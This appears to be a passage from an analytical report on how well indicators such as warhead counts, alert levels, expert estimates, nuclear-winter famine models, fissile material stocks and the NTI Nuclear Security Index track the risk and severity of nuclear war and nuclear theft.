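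Barrett and colleagues also had almost no evidence about whether a leader would launch. When an event has not happened in any of n cases, their method gives it an average probability of 1/(n + 2). They knew of only one false alarm, in 1995, that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, so the formula gives a one in three chance of launch. They acknowledge that the weaknesses of their approach may be most obvious here. Their crisis-only average of 1% a year, combined with their average of one crisis in about 37 years, implies roughly 0.4 mistaken launches per crisis. That seems too high, although the Cuban missile crisis, as a single case without a mistaken launch, cannot rule it out. On the other hand, the model leaves out many ways the systems could fail, which lowers its estimate.

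### Whether to lower alert levels

Kristensen and McKinzie argue that Russia and the United States each keep forces on high alert mainly because the other does. They found no plausible scenario in which deterrence required high alert, because submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate later. They cite a US Defense Department report's conclusion that even a Russian strike aimed at America's leaders could not prevent retaliation. Governments have also lowered alert levels before without causing instability. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1991, and NATO lengthened the preparation time for its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. But relations with Russia were unusually good for much of that period, so these cases are weaker evidence about what would happen when relations are bad.

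Opponents of lower alert levels worry most about a race to restore them in a crisis. If both countries had removed the warheads from their missiles, the first to put them back could attack while the other was still defenceless. Each would therefore have a reason to start early, which the other might take as preparation for war. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy rejected lower alert levels on these grounds. In 1999 a Pentagon official, Ted Warner, told Congress that many of the proposed measures were also impossible to verify, and that those that could be verified, such as removing warheads, were the most likely to start a race.

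Kristensen and McKinzie call the idea of a race to re-alert weapons a "straw man", because both countries already plan to disperse forces and raise readiness in a crisis. In *New Report*, a summary for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen adds that a race lasting three months would be much better than one lasting three hours. That is a good argument for measures that take months to reverse, if enough submarines remain at sea to make a first strike pointless, but a weaker one for measures that take only hours.

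McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, objects that the Trump administration's 2018 review kept forces on alert to deter a surprise attack without weighing that danger against the danger of a mistaken launch. The danger of a race to restore alert levels in a crisis can be weighed in a similar way. If countries lowered alert levels only in calm times and restored them in every crisis, they would avoid only the wars that false alarms start in calm times. Barrett and colleagues' averages put that risk at about 1% a year. With one crisis every 50 years, the race would have to add a 50% chance of war to each crisis to cancel out the benefit (0.01 ÷ 0.02). But if the calm-time risk is only 1 in 10,000 a year, an extra 0.5% per crisis would be enough. The scepticism of American officers in 1979 suggests that the calm-time risk is well below 1%, which makes the opponents' worry about a race more serious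 than Barrett and colleagues' model implies.

Two proposals might reduce the risk without a race. Podvig proposes that each country secretly take its forces off alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never be sure when they were unready. Brown and Lewis suggest that the president tell the military to plan for retaliation over days instead of minutes, while leaving some forces on alert. If either plan worked, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall, but outside estimates of the number of warheads on high alert might not change.

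### Escalation in a crisis

A leader who was losing a conventional war could also start a nuclear war deliberately, and alert levels are a poor measure of that danger. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, reports that in 2022 US agencies saw a 50% chance that President Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, which it did not. The overall chance was lower than 50% because it also depended on how likely Ukraine was to threaten Crimea. If that likelihood was one in five, for example, this route alone would have carried a 10% risk of nuclear use.

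If Russia had used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, it would probably have chosen a shorter-range one. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has about 1,794 warheads for such weapons, all in central storage. The warheads it was most likely to use were therefore neither deployed nor on high alert.

India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades in May 2025. Indian conventional weapons struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Pakistan could have taken the strikes as an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional. Pakistan had about 170 warheads both before and after the conflict, all in storage. India's stockpile grew from about 180 to 190 over the year, but no one could have inferred the conflict from these figures.

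If nuclear weapons had been used in Ukraine or South Asia, the conflict might still have stopped well short of a catastrophe. The chance of escalation after a first explosion matters as much as the chance of that explosion, and there is even less evidence about escalation.

### Expert estimates and the Doomsday Clock

Unlike warhead counts, expert estimates of the probability of nuclear war can account for every route to war and rise during a crisis. However, Scouras describes them as largely based on intuition. Hellman has estimated the chance that deterrence fails at around 1% a year, close to Barrett and colleagues' higher median of 0.9%. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman, and their figure covers only false alarms while his covers all causes of nuclear war.

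Experts' answers also depend on which event they have in mind. In Senator Lugar's 2005 survey, 79% of respondents thought terrorists were the more likely source of a nuclear attack, so the high answers are mostly not estimates of war between states. Forecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated something more relevant, the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 8% among nuclear specialists and 4% among superforecasters, equivalent to about 0.1% and 0.05% a year. These two groups agreed much more closely than Lugar's respondents did, but forecasters who rely on the same historical record can make the same mistakes.

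The Doomsday Clock is better known than any of these estimates. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, compared with 17 minutes in 1991. Its setting reflects wars, collapsing treaties and new weapons, all of which can matter more than the warhead total. But the clock has also covered climate change since 2007, and it now covers biological threats and AI, so a change may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. There is also no formula for turning seconds into a probability, so the clock is useful as a statement of specialists' concern but not as a measurement.

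Better substitutes would be the factors in the fault tree, such as the number of serious false alarms, the minutes available for a decision and the number of days nuclear powers spend in military crises. Anyone could estimate the number of crisis days from public information, but estimating the others depends on governments releasing data. Barrett and colleagues found that NORAD had released no false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. RAND, an American research organisation, also found no sign that the United States had a consistent method for assessing the risk of war by mistake.

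### The four tests for warhead counts

The world total of warheads is a poor guide to whether nuclear war is becoming more or less likely, because it depends heavily on how quickly Russia and the United States dismantle retired warheads. The number on high alert is a better guide, since fewer missiles ready to launch usually means fewer opportunities for a mistaken launch, but the dispute about restoring alert levels applies to it too.

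Neither figure captures the events that probably change the risk most, because SIPRI publishes its estimates once a year and these events can be over in days, like the India–Pakistan conflict, or minutes, like the false alarm of 1979. The alert figure relates mainly to war by false alarm or accident, and neither figure reflects how long leaders have to decide or how close they are to losing a conventional war.

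Nobody can validate these counts against nuclear wars, and the period without one is too short to help much. Barrett and colleagues assume that today's warning and launch procedures date from about 1975. On that assumption, the absence of a mistaken launch since then is about three times as likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 as if it is 2%, which is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Records of how often false alarms occur and how long officers take to resolve them would test the model much better, though they would not show what a president would do with a few minutes left.

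## Warhead totals and how bad a nuclear war would be

Even if the warhead count is a poor guide to the chance of nuclear war, it may show how bad a war would be, because it limits how many explosions there can be. This is the best defence of the count, but it holds only if deaths rise and fall with the number of explosions.

### Blast, fallout and cooling

People near a nuclear explosion die from its heat, blast and immediate radiation, and fallout can kill others later. An explosion at or near ground level draws up pulverised earth and buildings, which become radioactive and mostly fall back within a day. Explosions high above a city cause little local fallout, so fallout deaths depend heavily on how many weapons explode near the ground, as they would in an attack on missile silos. Smoke from burning cities could also cool the planet and ruin harvests, killing people in countries far from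 the war.

CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture at Stanford University, gives estimates by Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the effects of nuclear war since the 1980s. He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout, and that famine could kill up to ten times as many as explosions. He adds that deaths from explosions are fairly easy to calculate, unlike deaths from famine.

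### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash from a nuclear explosion ignites buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises and draws in wind from all sides. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) gives the usual criteria, which come from the Second World War. Half the buildings in an area of at least 1.3 square kilometres must be burning at the same time, with at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre and little wind.

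The column carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. Soot can reach the stratosphere even if the column doesn't lift it that far, because the dark particles absorb sunlight, warm the air around them and rise with it. Eos reports that observations of smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 confirmed this "self-lofting". Those fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, but even the smallest war in the famine studies produces 250 times as much.

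Winds then spread the soot around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools quickly, and rainfall declines. In one simulation that Hess describes, 5 million tonnes of soot shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years after the war.

### Deaths at different numbers of weapons

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. The last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. In each scenario, every weapon hits an urban target, and countries use up their stored food in the first year and stop trading food. The last column shows the number of people without food by the end of the second year if everyone else gets just enough and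 people eat half the grain that now feeds animals.

| Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
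| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

As the number of weapons grows, famine deaths rise steeply at first, then more slowly. Between 100 and 250 of the smallest weapons, each extra weapon adds about 4.5 million deaths. With 100-kiloton weapons, each extra one adds about 1.7 million between 250 and 500, but only 0.7 million between 500 and 4,400. The 4,400-weapon scenario is a different war in different countries, so the curve is only rough.

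Part of the flattening occurs because attackers run out of large, dense cities, so the soot per 100-kiloton weapon falls from about 150,000 tonnes in the war with 250 weapons to 34,000 in the war with 4,400. Each added layer of soot also blocks less sunlight than the one before. If one layer blocks half the light, an identical second layer blocks half of what remains, a quarter of the original. In the Rutgers simulations, 30 times as much soot caused a 13 times larger reduction in sunlight over farmland. Deaths are also limited by the size of the population, and the largest war already starves 80% of the 6.7 billion people in the model.

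Cutting a high total by a large fraction may therefore reduce deaths by a smaller fraction. If the attackers in the largest war used 2,200 weapons instead of 4,400, a straight line between the last two rows gives about 30% fewer famine deaths. A logarithmic curve, which flattens as the other rows suggest, gives about 17% fewer. Direct deaths also rise more slowly than the number of weapons, increasing 2.2-fold between the last two rows while the number of weapons increases almost ninefold.

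### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

All the famine figures assume that a lot of soot rises too high for rain to wash it out. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, concluded that it would not. They simulated the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Hess compares their work with a 2014 study of the same war by Michael Mills, Toon, Alan Robock and others, who predicted the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years.

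Both groups used the same climate model and similar amounts of soot, 3.7 million tonnes for Los Alamos and 5 million for Mills's group. The main difference was the height of the soot. Mills's group placed it between about 9 and 13.5 km up, based on simulations of the 1943 Hamburg firestorm and a Canadian wildfire, and within weeks 60 to 70% of it was in the stratosphere. The Los Alamos group simulated the fires themselves and found that most of the soot stayed below 9 km, where rain removed 78% of it within two months. In the Los Alamos simulation, temperatures were outside their normal range for only a few years.

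Robock and colleagues replied that the fires in the Los Alamos simulation were too weak. The simulated target was a suburb of Atlanta with about 9 kg of fuel per square metre, less than a quarter of the amount needed for a firestorm and less than a tenth of the estimates for Indian and Pakistani cities. The simulation lasted only 40 minutes, whereas the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. The Los Alamos group then ran simulations with 40 and about 720 kg per square metre. The higher fuel load produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but the group still did not expect a firestorm alone to put much soot into the stratosphere.

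The Los Alamos group also assumed dry air, which is a more serious weakness. When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that dry plumes are not hot enough to reach the stratosphere but moist ones can be. Leaving out moisture therefore comes close to assuming that the smoke won't reach the stratosphere. But moisture can also produce rain that washes soot out of the plume, and nobody knows how much would be lost this way.

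The Los Alamos group has a better argument about buildings. Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, and a collapsed concrete building may smoulder for lack of oxygen instead of feeding a firestorm. The firestorm in Hiroshima burned a largely wooden city, and Nagasaki had no firestorm. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, modelled individual plumes and also found that intense fires send a much larger share of their soot into the stratosphere. The amount of burnable material in real cities therefore matters more than the choice of climate model.

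### Evidence from Kuwait and Hiroshima

Sceptics often cite the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991. The astronomer Carl Sagan had predicted that smoke from more than 600 burning wells could disrupt the Asian monsoon, according to *Опасения подтверждаются* (Andreev, 2026), a report for the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. The smoke blocked 75 to 80% of sunlight locally but stayed below about 6 km and soon washed out. This shows that a large amount of black smoke is not enough to cool the planet. But the wells were separate fires spread over a wide area, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a single fire across a city.

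The newest evidence comes from Hiroshima. As Starr (2026), in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*, reports, the navigator of the plane that dropped the bomb wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when he was about 757 km away at a height of 7.4 km. A military memorandum says that haze, and not the curve of the Earth, had ended the crew's view. David Romps and colleagues inferred that the cloud was still above the horizon and calculated how tall it must have been. For straight lines of sight, two objects at heights h and H can just see each other over the horizon when the distance between them is

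D = √(2Rh) + √(2RH)

where R is the Earth's radius. With D = 757 km and h = 7.4 km, H is about 16 km. The atmosphere bends light around the Earth, which lowers the answer, and Romps and colleagues put the minimum at 11.3 km with 95% confidence.

That height is within the range where Mills's group placed its soot, and well above the level where most of the Los Alamos soot stayed. If the memorandum is right about the haze, the plume is good evidence that a nuclear firestorm can lift smoke that high. It doesn't show how much soot the plume contained or whether a concrete city would burn the same way. Over India and Pakistan the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 km, so soot there would still have to rise by self-lofting to reach it. At Hamburg's latitude it begins at about 11 km, which makes the sceptics' case weaker for a war between Russia and the United States.

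### The National Academies' report

Congress asked the US National Academies to review the subject. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from explosion to famine and is relatively large for the fires, their emissions and the human response. It recommended that researchers run different models on the same scenarios and compare the results. It did not choose between the two groups, run its own models, estimate deaths or cover fallout.

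The report is more critical of the scenarios researchers have used. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers, and some assumed that countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and they want future scenarios to include a realistic mix of urban and other targets. The 4,400 urban strikes in the Rutgers study look extreme in both number and choice of targets.

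Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists largely agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the planet substantially. He argues that the remaining dispute is between university scientists, who warn of severe cooling, and weapons laboratories, which play it down. This division is a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it doesn't show how a concrete city would burn. Toon says no federal agency has set up a research programme. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

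The famine estimates matter even if they are not very likely to be right. If there is a 7% chance that the largest war would starve 5.3 billion people, and otherwise nobody would starve, famine adds about 370 million expected deaths, slightly more than the explosions. Few known facts justify a probability below 7%. Explosions alone would kill about 5% of the people in the model, so whether a major nuclear war would kill most of humanity or a much smaller share depends largely on which side of the soot dispute is right.

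### Yield, targets, season and food

Three of the wars in the table have the same warhead total, 250 weapons, but famine deaths more than double as the yield of each weapon rises from 15 to 100 kilotons.

Targets matter at least as much, because a missile silo in open country has little around it to burn. Location can matter too. In new modelling reported by Le Page (2026) in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, a small war in the tropics does as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one between Russia and the United States. But the extra ultraviolet light would kill far fewer people than famine would. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that it would cause thousands of additional deaths after a war between India and Pakistan.

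The season in which a nuclear war starts mainly affects how much plant life it destroys. Andreev cites Russian calculations that a war in July would destroy all vegetation in the Northern Hemisphere, while a war in January would destroy between a quarter and all of the vegetation in Europe, Siberia and North America. Mills's group found that starting the war in January or May made little difference to the cooling. A war just after the harvest would leave more food in storage, but the cooling would last for years, so the extra food would delay a famine more than prevent it.

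Trade could matter more than any of these. In the Rutgers model, about 350 million people would lack enough food if countries stopped trading it, even with no war and normal harvests. That is more than the 255 million who would die in the smallest war, because in the war scenario people eat some of the grain now fed to animals. Most of those 255 million deaths therefore result from the assumption that trade stops. If countries shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but with 150 million tonnes there would be too little however it was shared.

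Governments would probably not share food equally. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that even a limited war could sharply raise food prices and cause water and power systems to fail. The Rutgers team left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make famine worse. It also left out cold-tolerant crops and foods that need little sunlight, which could save many lives if countries prepared them in advance.

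### What the fall from the Cold War peak achieved

The world total is about 83% below its Cold War peak of roughly 70,000 warheads. If countries used half their weapons, a war at the peak would have involved around 35,000. A war today would involve about 4,900, half the usable stockpile, which is slightly more than the 4,400 in the largest Rutgers scenario. Even if the war at the peak had starved everyone on Earth, a war with 4,400 weapons would starve 80% as many people. By this measure, an 83% cut in warheads reduced the worst case by at most a fifth.

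That fifth may matter more than its size suggests, because the world could recover with over a billion survivors but not with none. The cuts also achieved more if a modern war would involve closer to 2,000 warheads, or if the Los Alamos group is right that most deaths would come from explosions and fallout. But Ross cites research finding that even today's smaller arsenals could cool the planet as much as the last ice age did.

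### Direction and sensitivity

Changes in the warhead count show fairly well whether a nuclear war would be more or less severe. With the same yields and targets, fewer explosions mean fewer deaths, and none of the groups in the soot dispute disagrees. But the count can mislead when a country replaces many small weapons with fewer large ones.

The world total has poor sensitivity because it gives every warhead the same weight. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, 3% of the total, but in a war on that scale deaths rise steeply with the number of weapons used. The Rutgers figures imply roughly 450 million more famine deaths if the two countries used 200 weapons of 15 kilotons instead of 100. Yet another 100 warheads would raise the world total by less than 1%, and Russia and the United States could offset that increase by dismantling retired warheads.

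## Fissile material stocks, the NTI Index and nuclear terrorism

Warhead totals count only finished weapons. To build a new one, a government or terrorist group would first need highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which are much harder to make than the other parts of a simple bomb. The world's stock of these weapons-usable materials might therefore also track nuclear danger. So might the Nuclear Threat Initiative's Nuclear Security Index (the NTI Index), which scores countries on how well they protect their nuclear plants and these materials.

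Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form used in bombs. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, and the uranium in weapons is usually enriched to about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors. Spent reactor fuel is too radioactive for thieves to handle easily, but they can carry away plutonium that a reprocessing plant has separated from it.

### Stocks at the start of 2025

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that the world had about 1,810 tonnes.

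| Tonnes | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Total | 1,240 | 570 |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | About 8 | 165 |

Safeguards are inspections and audits, mostly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check that governments have not diverted material to weapons. They cover less than 1% of the uranium and 29% of the plutonium. The plutonium figure includes about 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States is entitled to monitor but, according to IPFM, probably no longer inspects. Inspectors don't guard the material, so a low share under safeguards means that outsiders cannot check the accounts, not that the material is easy to steal.

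Efforts to dispose of surplus plutonium have stalled. Russia formally left a disposal agreement with the United States in October 2025. The United States had ended its own disposal programme that May and offered the plutonium to industry instead. The offer doesn't change the world's total stock, but moving plutonium from government stores to private companies would create new sites and shipments to protect.

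### One bomb's worth

The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one nuclear explosive, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium (strictly, of the uranium-235 in it). These amounts are about 0.0014% of the world's plutonium and 0.002% of its highly enriched uranium. IPFM rounds its total for highly enriched uranium to the nearest 10 tonnes, which is 400 times the significant quantity.

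The large total matters for governments because they could enlarge their arsenals for years without producing more plutonium. The plutonium in weapons or available for them is enough for about 17,500 bombs by the IAEA's measure, well above today's 12,187 warheads. For terrorists, a combined total obscures an important difference between uranium and plutonium. The simplest bomb design fires one piece of uranium into another and does not work with plutonium. It also needs more uranium than the IAEA's "significant quantity", since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg.

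The risk of theft depends on how many sites hold fissile material and how secure each one is. Suppose that 100 sites each hold enough for at least one bomb, and that each has a 0.001% chance per year of losing that much to thieves. Chances this small can simply be added, so the total yearly risk is about 100 × 0.001%, or 0.1%. Two governments then empty one site each, removing 100 tonnes in total, while a third stops paying its guards and the chance of theft at its site rises to 1%.

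New risk = 97 × 0.001% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

The world's stock has fallen by more than 5%, but the risk of theft is eleven times what it was.

Iran's uranium is an example of a small stock that matters more than its weight suggests. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) cites reports that Iran moved roughly 400 kg of highly enriched uranium before the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. At 60% enrichment, this is about ten significant quantities but only 0.03% of the world's stock. Material is more vulnerable during conflict and transport, and the new location might have had weaker protection. A year later, the uranium's fate was still uncertain, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026).

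The number of countries with weapons-usable material may be a better guide to the risk of theft than the tonnage. Economist Impact, the research company that compiled the 2023 edition of the NTI Index, counted 32 countries with at least 1 kg in 2012 and 22 in 2018, after ten had removed all or most of theirs. One of them was Ukraine, whose stock was tiny compared with Russia's but would have been in a war zone since 2022 if it had stayed there. Progress has almost stopped, and Neakrase reports that only two countries have eliminated their material since 2016.

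### How NTI scores countries

The index has three rankings, as NTI explains. The first scores the 22 countries with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material on protection against theft. The second scores the other 154 countries and areas on their support for global efforts, because thieves could hide in them or pass through. The third scores 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities on protection against sabotage. Each ranking draws on the same five categories, which had these weights in 2023:

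| Category | Theft | Support for global efforts | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 19% | – | 5% |
| Security and control measures | 27% | – | 30% |
| Global norms, such as treaties | 19% | 45% | 23% |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 19% | 30% | 23% |
| Risk environment, such as corruption and conflict | 16% | 25% | 19% |

Countries score from 0 to 100 in each category, and the overall score is the weighted sum. Norms and domestic commitments together make up 38% of the theft score, compared with 27% for measures such as physical protection, staff vetting and cybersecurity.

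Economist Impact's researchers relied on public sources, mainly laws and regulations. Where possible they used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country requires nuclear facilities to protect against cyberattack, so that another team would probably reach the same score. Governments could comment on the draft results. Of the 49 countries and areas, 26 sent official responses in 2023, but the United Kingdom was the only nuclear-armed country among them.

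NTI also updates the questions for each edition and "backscores" earlier editions by applying the new questions to the information available at the time. A fall in a country's score between editions should therefore reflect a change in the country rather than in the questions. However, new scores can't be compared with those NTI originally published for earlier editions.

The method works least well for military sites, although more than two-thirds of the world's material is in weapons or available for them. Where the armed forces guard the material and publish little, the researchers sometimes judged how well it was protected by how sophisticated the country's military was. They also assumed that Israel and North Korea vet their nuclear staff, because the military runs a strict regime in both countries. Neither assumption would change if the guards at a secret site were ill-disciplined.

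### The 2026 edition

NTI (2026) found that scores had fallen dramatically for both Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia's score fell mainly because the country had suspended international cooperation and produced more material. The American score had the largest drop between editions of any country so far. The largest cause was the loss of independence at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, though the United States had also suspended cooperation.

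Elsewhere, most countries had made slow progress or none. According to NTI's article on the 2026 data, only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff to report suspicious behaviour, and only 12 require yearly cybersecurity assessments. Thirty-three hold joint exercises between a site's own guards and outside forces such as the police, but only 21 do so every year.

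The reporting figure probably deserves the most attention, because insiders played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. In 2014, sabotage at the Doel power plant in Belgium shut down a reactor and did about €30 million of damage. After seven years, investigators confirmed that an insider was responsible but did not find enough evidence to charge anyone.

### Whether the American score means theft is more likely

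The size of the American fall partly reflects how NTI scores regulators. In 2023, having an independent regulator was a single yes-or-no item worth 41% of a category that made up 19% of the theft score, so a country whose answer changed from yes to no would lose about 8 points (0.41 × 0.19 × 100). By comparison, the median score of countries with material fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 edition, which NTI reported as the first such fall in the index's history. If the 2026 weights are similar, that one change could account for a record fall even if security had not changed at any site.

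The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) loss of independence is well documented. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that President Donald Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair, moved some of the agency's authority to the Department of Energy and required White House review of all NRC draft rules.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not regulate most American weapons-usable material, which belongs to the Department of Energy and the armed forces. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, its security inspections cover commercial reactors and "Category I" fuel plants, which handle enough material for a bomb. The reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which would have to be enriched further to make a bomb. If sites under the NRC accounted for, say, a twentieth of the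 national risk of theft, doubling the risk at those sites would raise the total by only 5%.

The evidence that sabotage has become more likely is stronger. The Financial Express' *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* reports that the NRC voted to end the mock attacks on reactors that it had run since 1991. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links the decision to growing interference by the Trump administration. The law firm Morgan Lewis puts the reduction in resources for security inspections at about 50%. We would expect these changes if a regulator's independence affects security, though the NRC might have made the same decision anyway.

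The drills were also one of the few direct tests of protection, because they showed whether mock attackers could reach their target. Their results were better evidence of a plant's security than the existence of an independent regulator, so phasing out the drills makes it harder to learn whether the lower score reflects a real change in danger.

### Criticisms of the index and NTI's answers

A country can score well for having security rules even if its guards don't follow them. NTI (2020) named Pakistan the most improved country among those with fissile material, largely because it had adopted new regulations. That is a reason for optimism, but not evidence that guards behaved differently. Economist Impact acknowledges that it could not assess individual sites because their security arrangements are secret. It assumed that a country with appropriate laws is more likely to have sound procedures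 at each site.

That assumption failed in the United States in July 2012, when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the country stores highly enriched uranium. Cameras had been out of order, and guards had become used to false alarms. The United States had extensive rules, however, and still came first for security and control measures in the 2014 NTI Index.

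Prabhu (2014), in *How To Read the NTI's Nuclear Materials Security Index*, objects to the assumption that more material and more sites mean more risk. He compares it to treating everyone who drinks as an alcoholic. The assumption counts against countries with nuclear-powered submarines and countries such as India that reprocess spent fuel to reuse the plutonium, even if they build security into every stage. He also doubts that treaty membership or public unrest indicates much about security. He argues that mass protests in Delhi over a rape case did not threaten nuclear material, whereas a Taliban attack on a Pakistani base that housed it did.

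NTI has partly addressed the point about unrest. The 2026 edition maps conflicts and violent demonstrations and scores them by their distance from nuclear facilities. NTI has moved in the opposite direction on fuel cycles, adding questions about reprocessing and plutonium fuel because it regards separated plutonium as a "significant and unnecessary" risk.

NTI's argument is stronger, at least for large reprocessing plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Its accounts alone could not show whether somebody had taken enough for a bomb. Cameras and guards reduce the danger, as Prabhu would expect, but they have to compensate for a weakness that countries without such plants don't have. His objection is more convincing for sealed submarine fuel, which is hard to steal in small amounts.

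Users who disagree with the weights can change them in NTI's spreadsheet. NTI and Economist Impact defend low scores for secretive countries by arguing that secrecy reduces other countries' confidence. That is a fair reason to press for openness, but a secretive country's material may still be well protected.

The most serious weakness is that nobody has tested the scores against thefts. The GHS Index, a similar score for disease, could at least be compared with what happened in a real pandemic. Economist Impact compares the theft score with other indices. In 2023 it correlated with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality (0.89), a measure of peacefulness (0.87) and income per person (0.76). These correlations are partly automatic, because the score already includes conflict, corruption and effective government. Regulatory quality alone accounts for about 79% of the variation in scores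 (0.89²), so the index may add little to what people could infer from how well a country is governed.

A country can rank high for protecting its nuclear facilities and still face serious danger. The United Arab Emirates rose to fourth place in 2026, according to The National's *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026), and drones struck a nuclear facility there the same year. The attack doesn't refute the ranking, since good protection can limit the damage without deterring a military enemy.

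### Recorded thefts and seizures

The IAEA's trafficking database lists more than 4,000 incidents that governments have reported since 1993. Most involve radioactive material that cannot cause a nuclear explosion, such as lost or stolen medical and industrial sources. Only about 20 known cases involve stolen highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The largest confirmed seizures, in St Petersburg and Prague in 1994, were each of about 3 kg of uranium, roughly an eighth of a significant quantity.

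In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months, in amounts too small for the plant's accounts to reveal. Police caught him by chance while arresting his neighbours for another crime. In most known cases, nobody noticed that material was missing until it was seized, so the number of undiscovered thefts could be large or close to zero.

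Violent break-ins are rarer. In November 2007 two armed groups entered South Africa's Pelindaba site, which held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One group reached the emergency control centre and shot a worker before escaping. The intruders took no uranium, and investigators never established whether they had wanted it. A database of stolen material would omit the incident, although the break-in may have come closer to a catastrophic theft than any recorded seizure.

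These records cannot validate the NTI Index. Most of the known thefts came from former Soviet plants in the 1990s, before the first edition in 2012. If each of the 22 countries with material has had a 0.1% chance per year of losing a bomb's worth to theft since then, the probability of no such theft in 14 years would be about 73%. If the risk were twice as high, it would be 54%. A record with no such thefts would therefore be consistent with either level of risk, and it would not show whether the risk was higher in low-scoring countries.

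### How likely nuclear terrorism is

The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that nuclear terrorism is extremely unlikely because a group would have to succeed at about 20 separate tasks. It would have to find material, corrupt insiders without walking into a police trap, recruit skilled people, build the bomb in secret, move it to the target and set it off. If it had a 50% chance at each task, its chance of completing all 20 would be

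0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

Two past cases partly support Mueller. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and apparently fell for a fraud. The Aum Shinrikyo cult looked into nuclear weapons and gave up.

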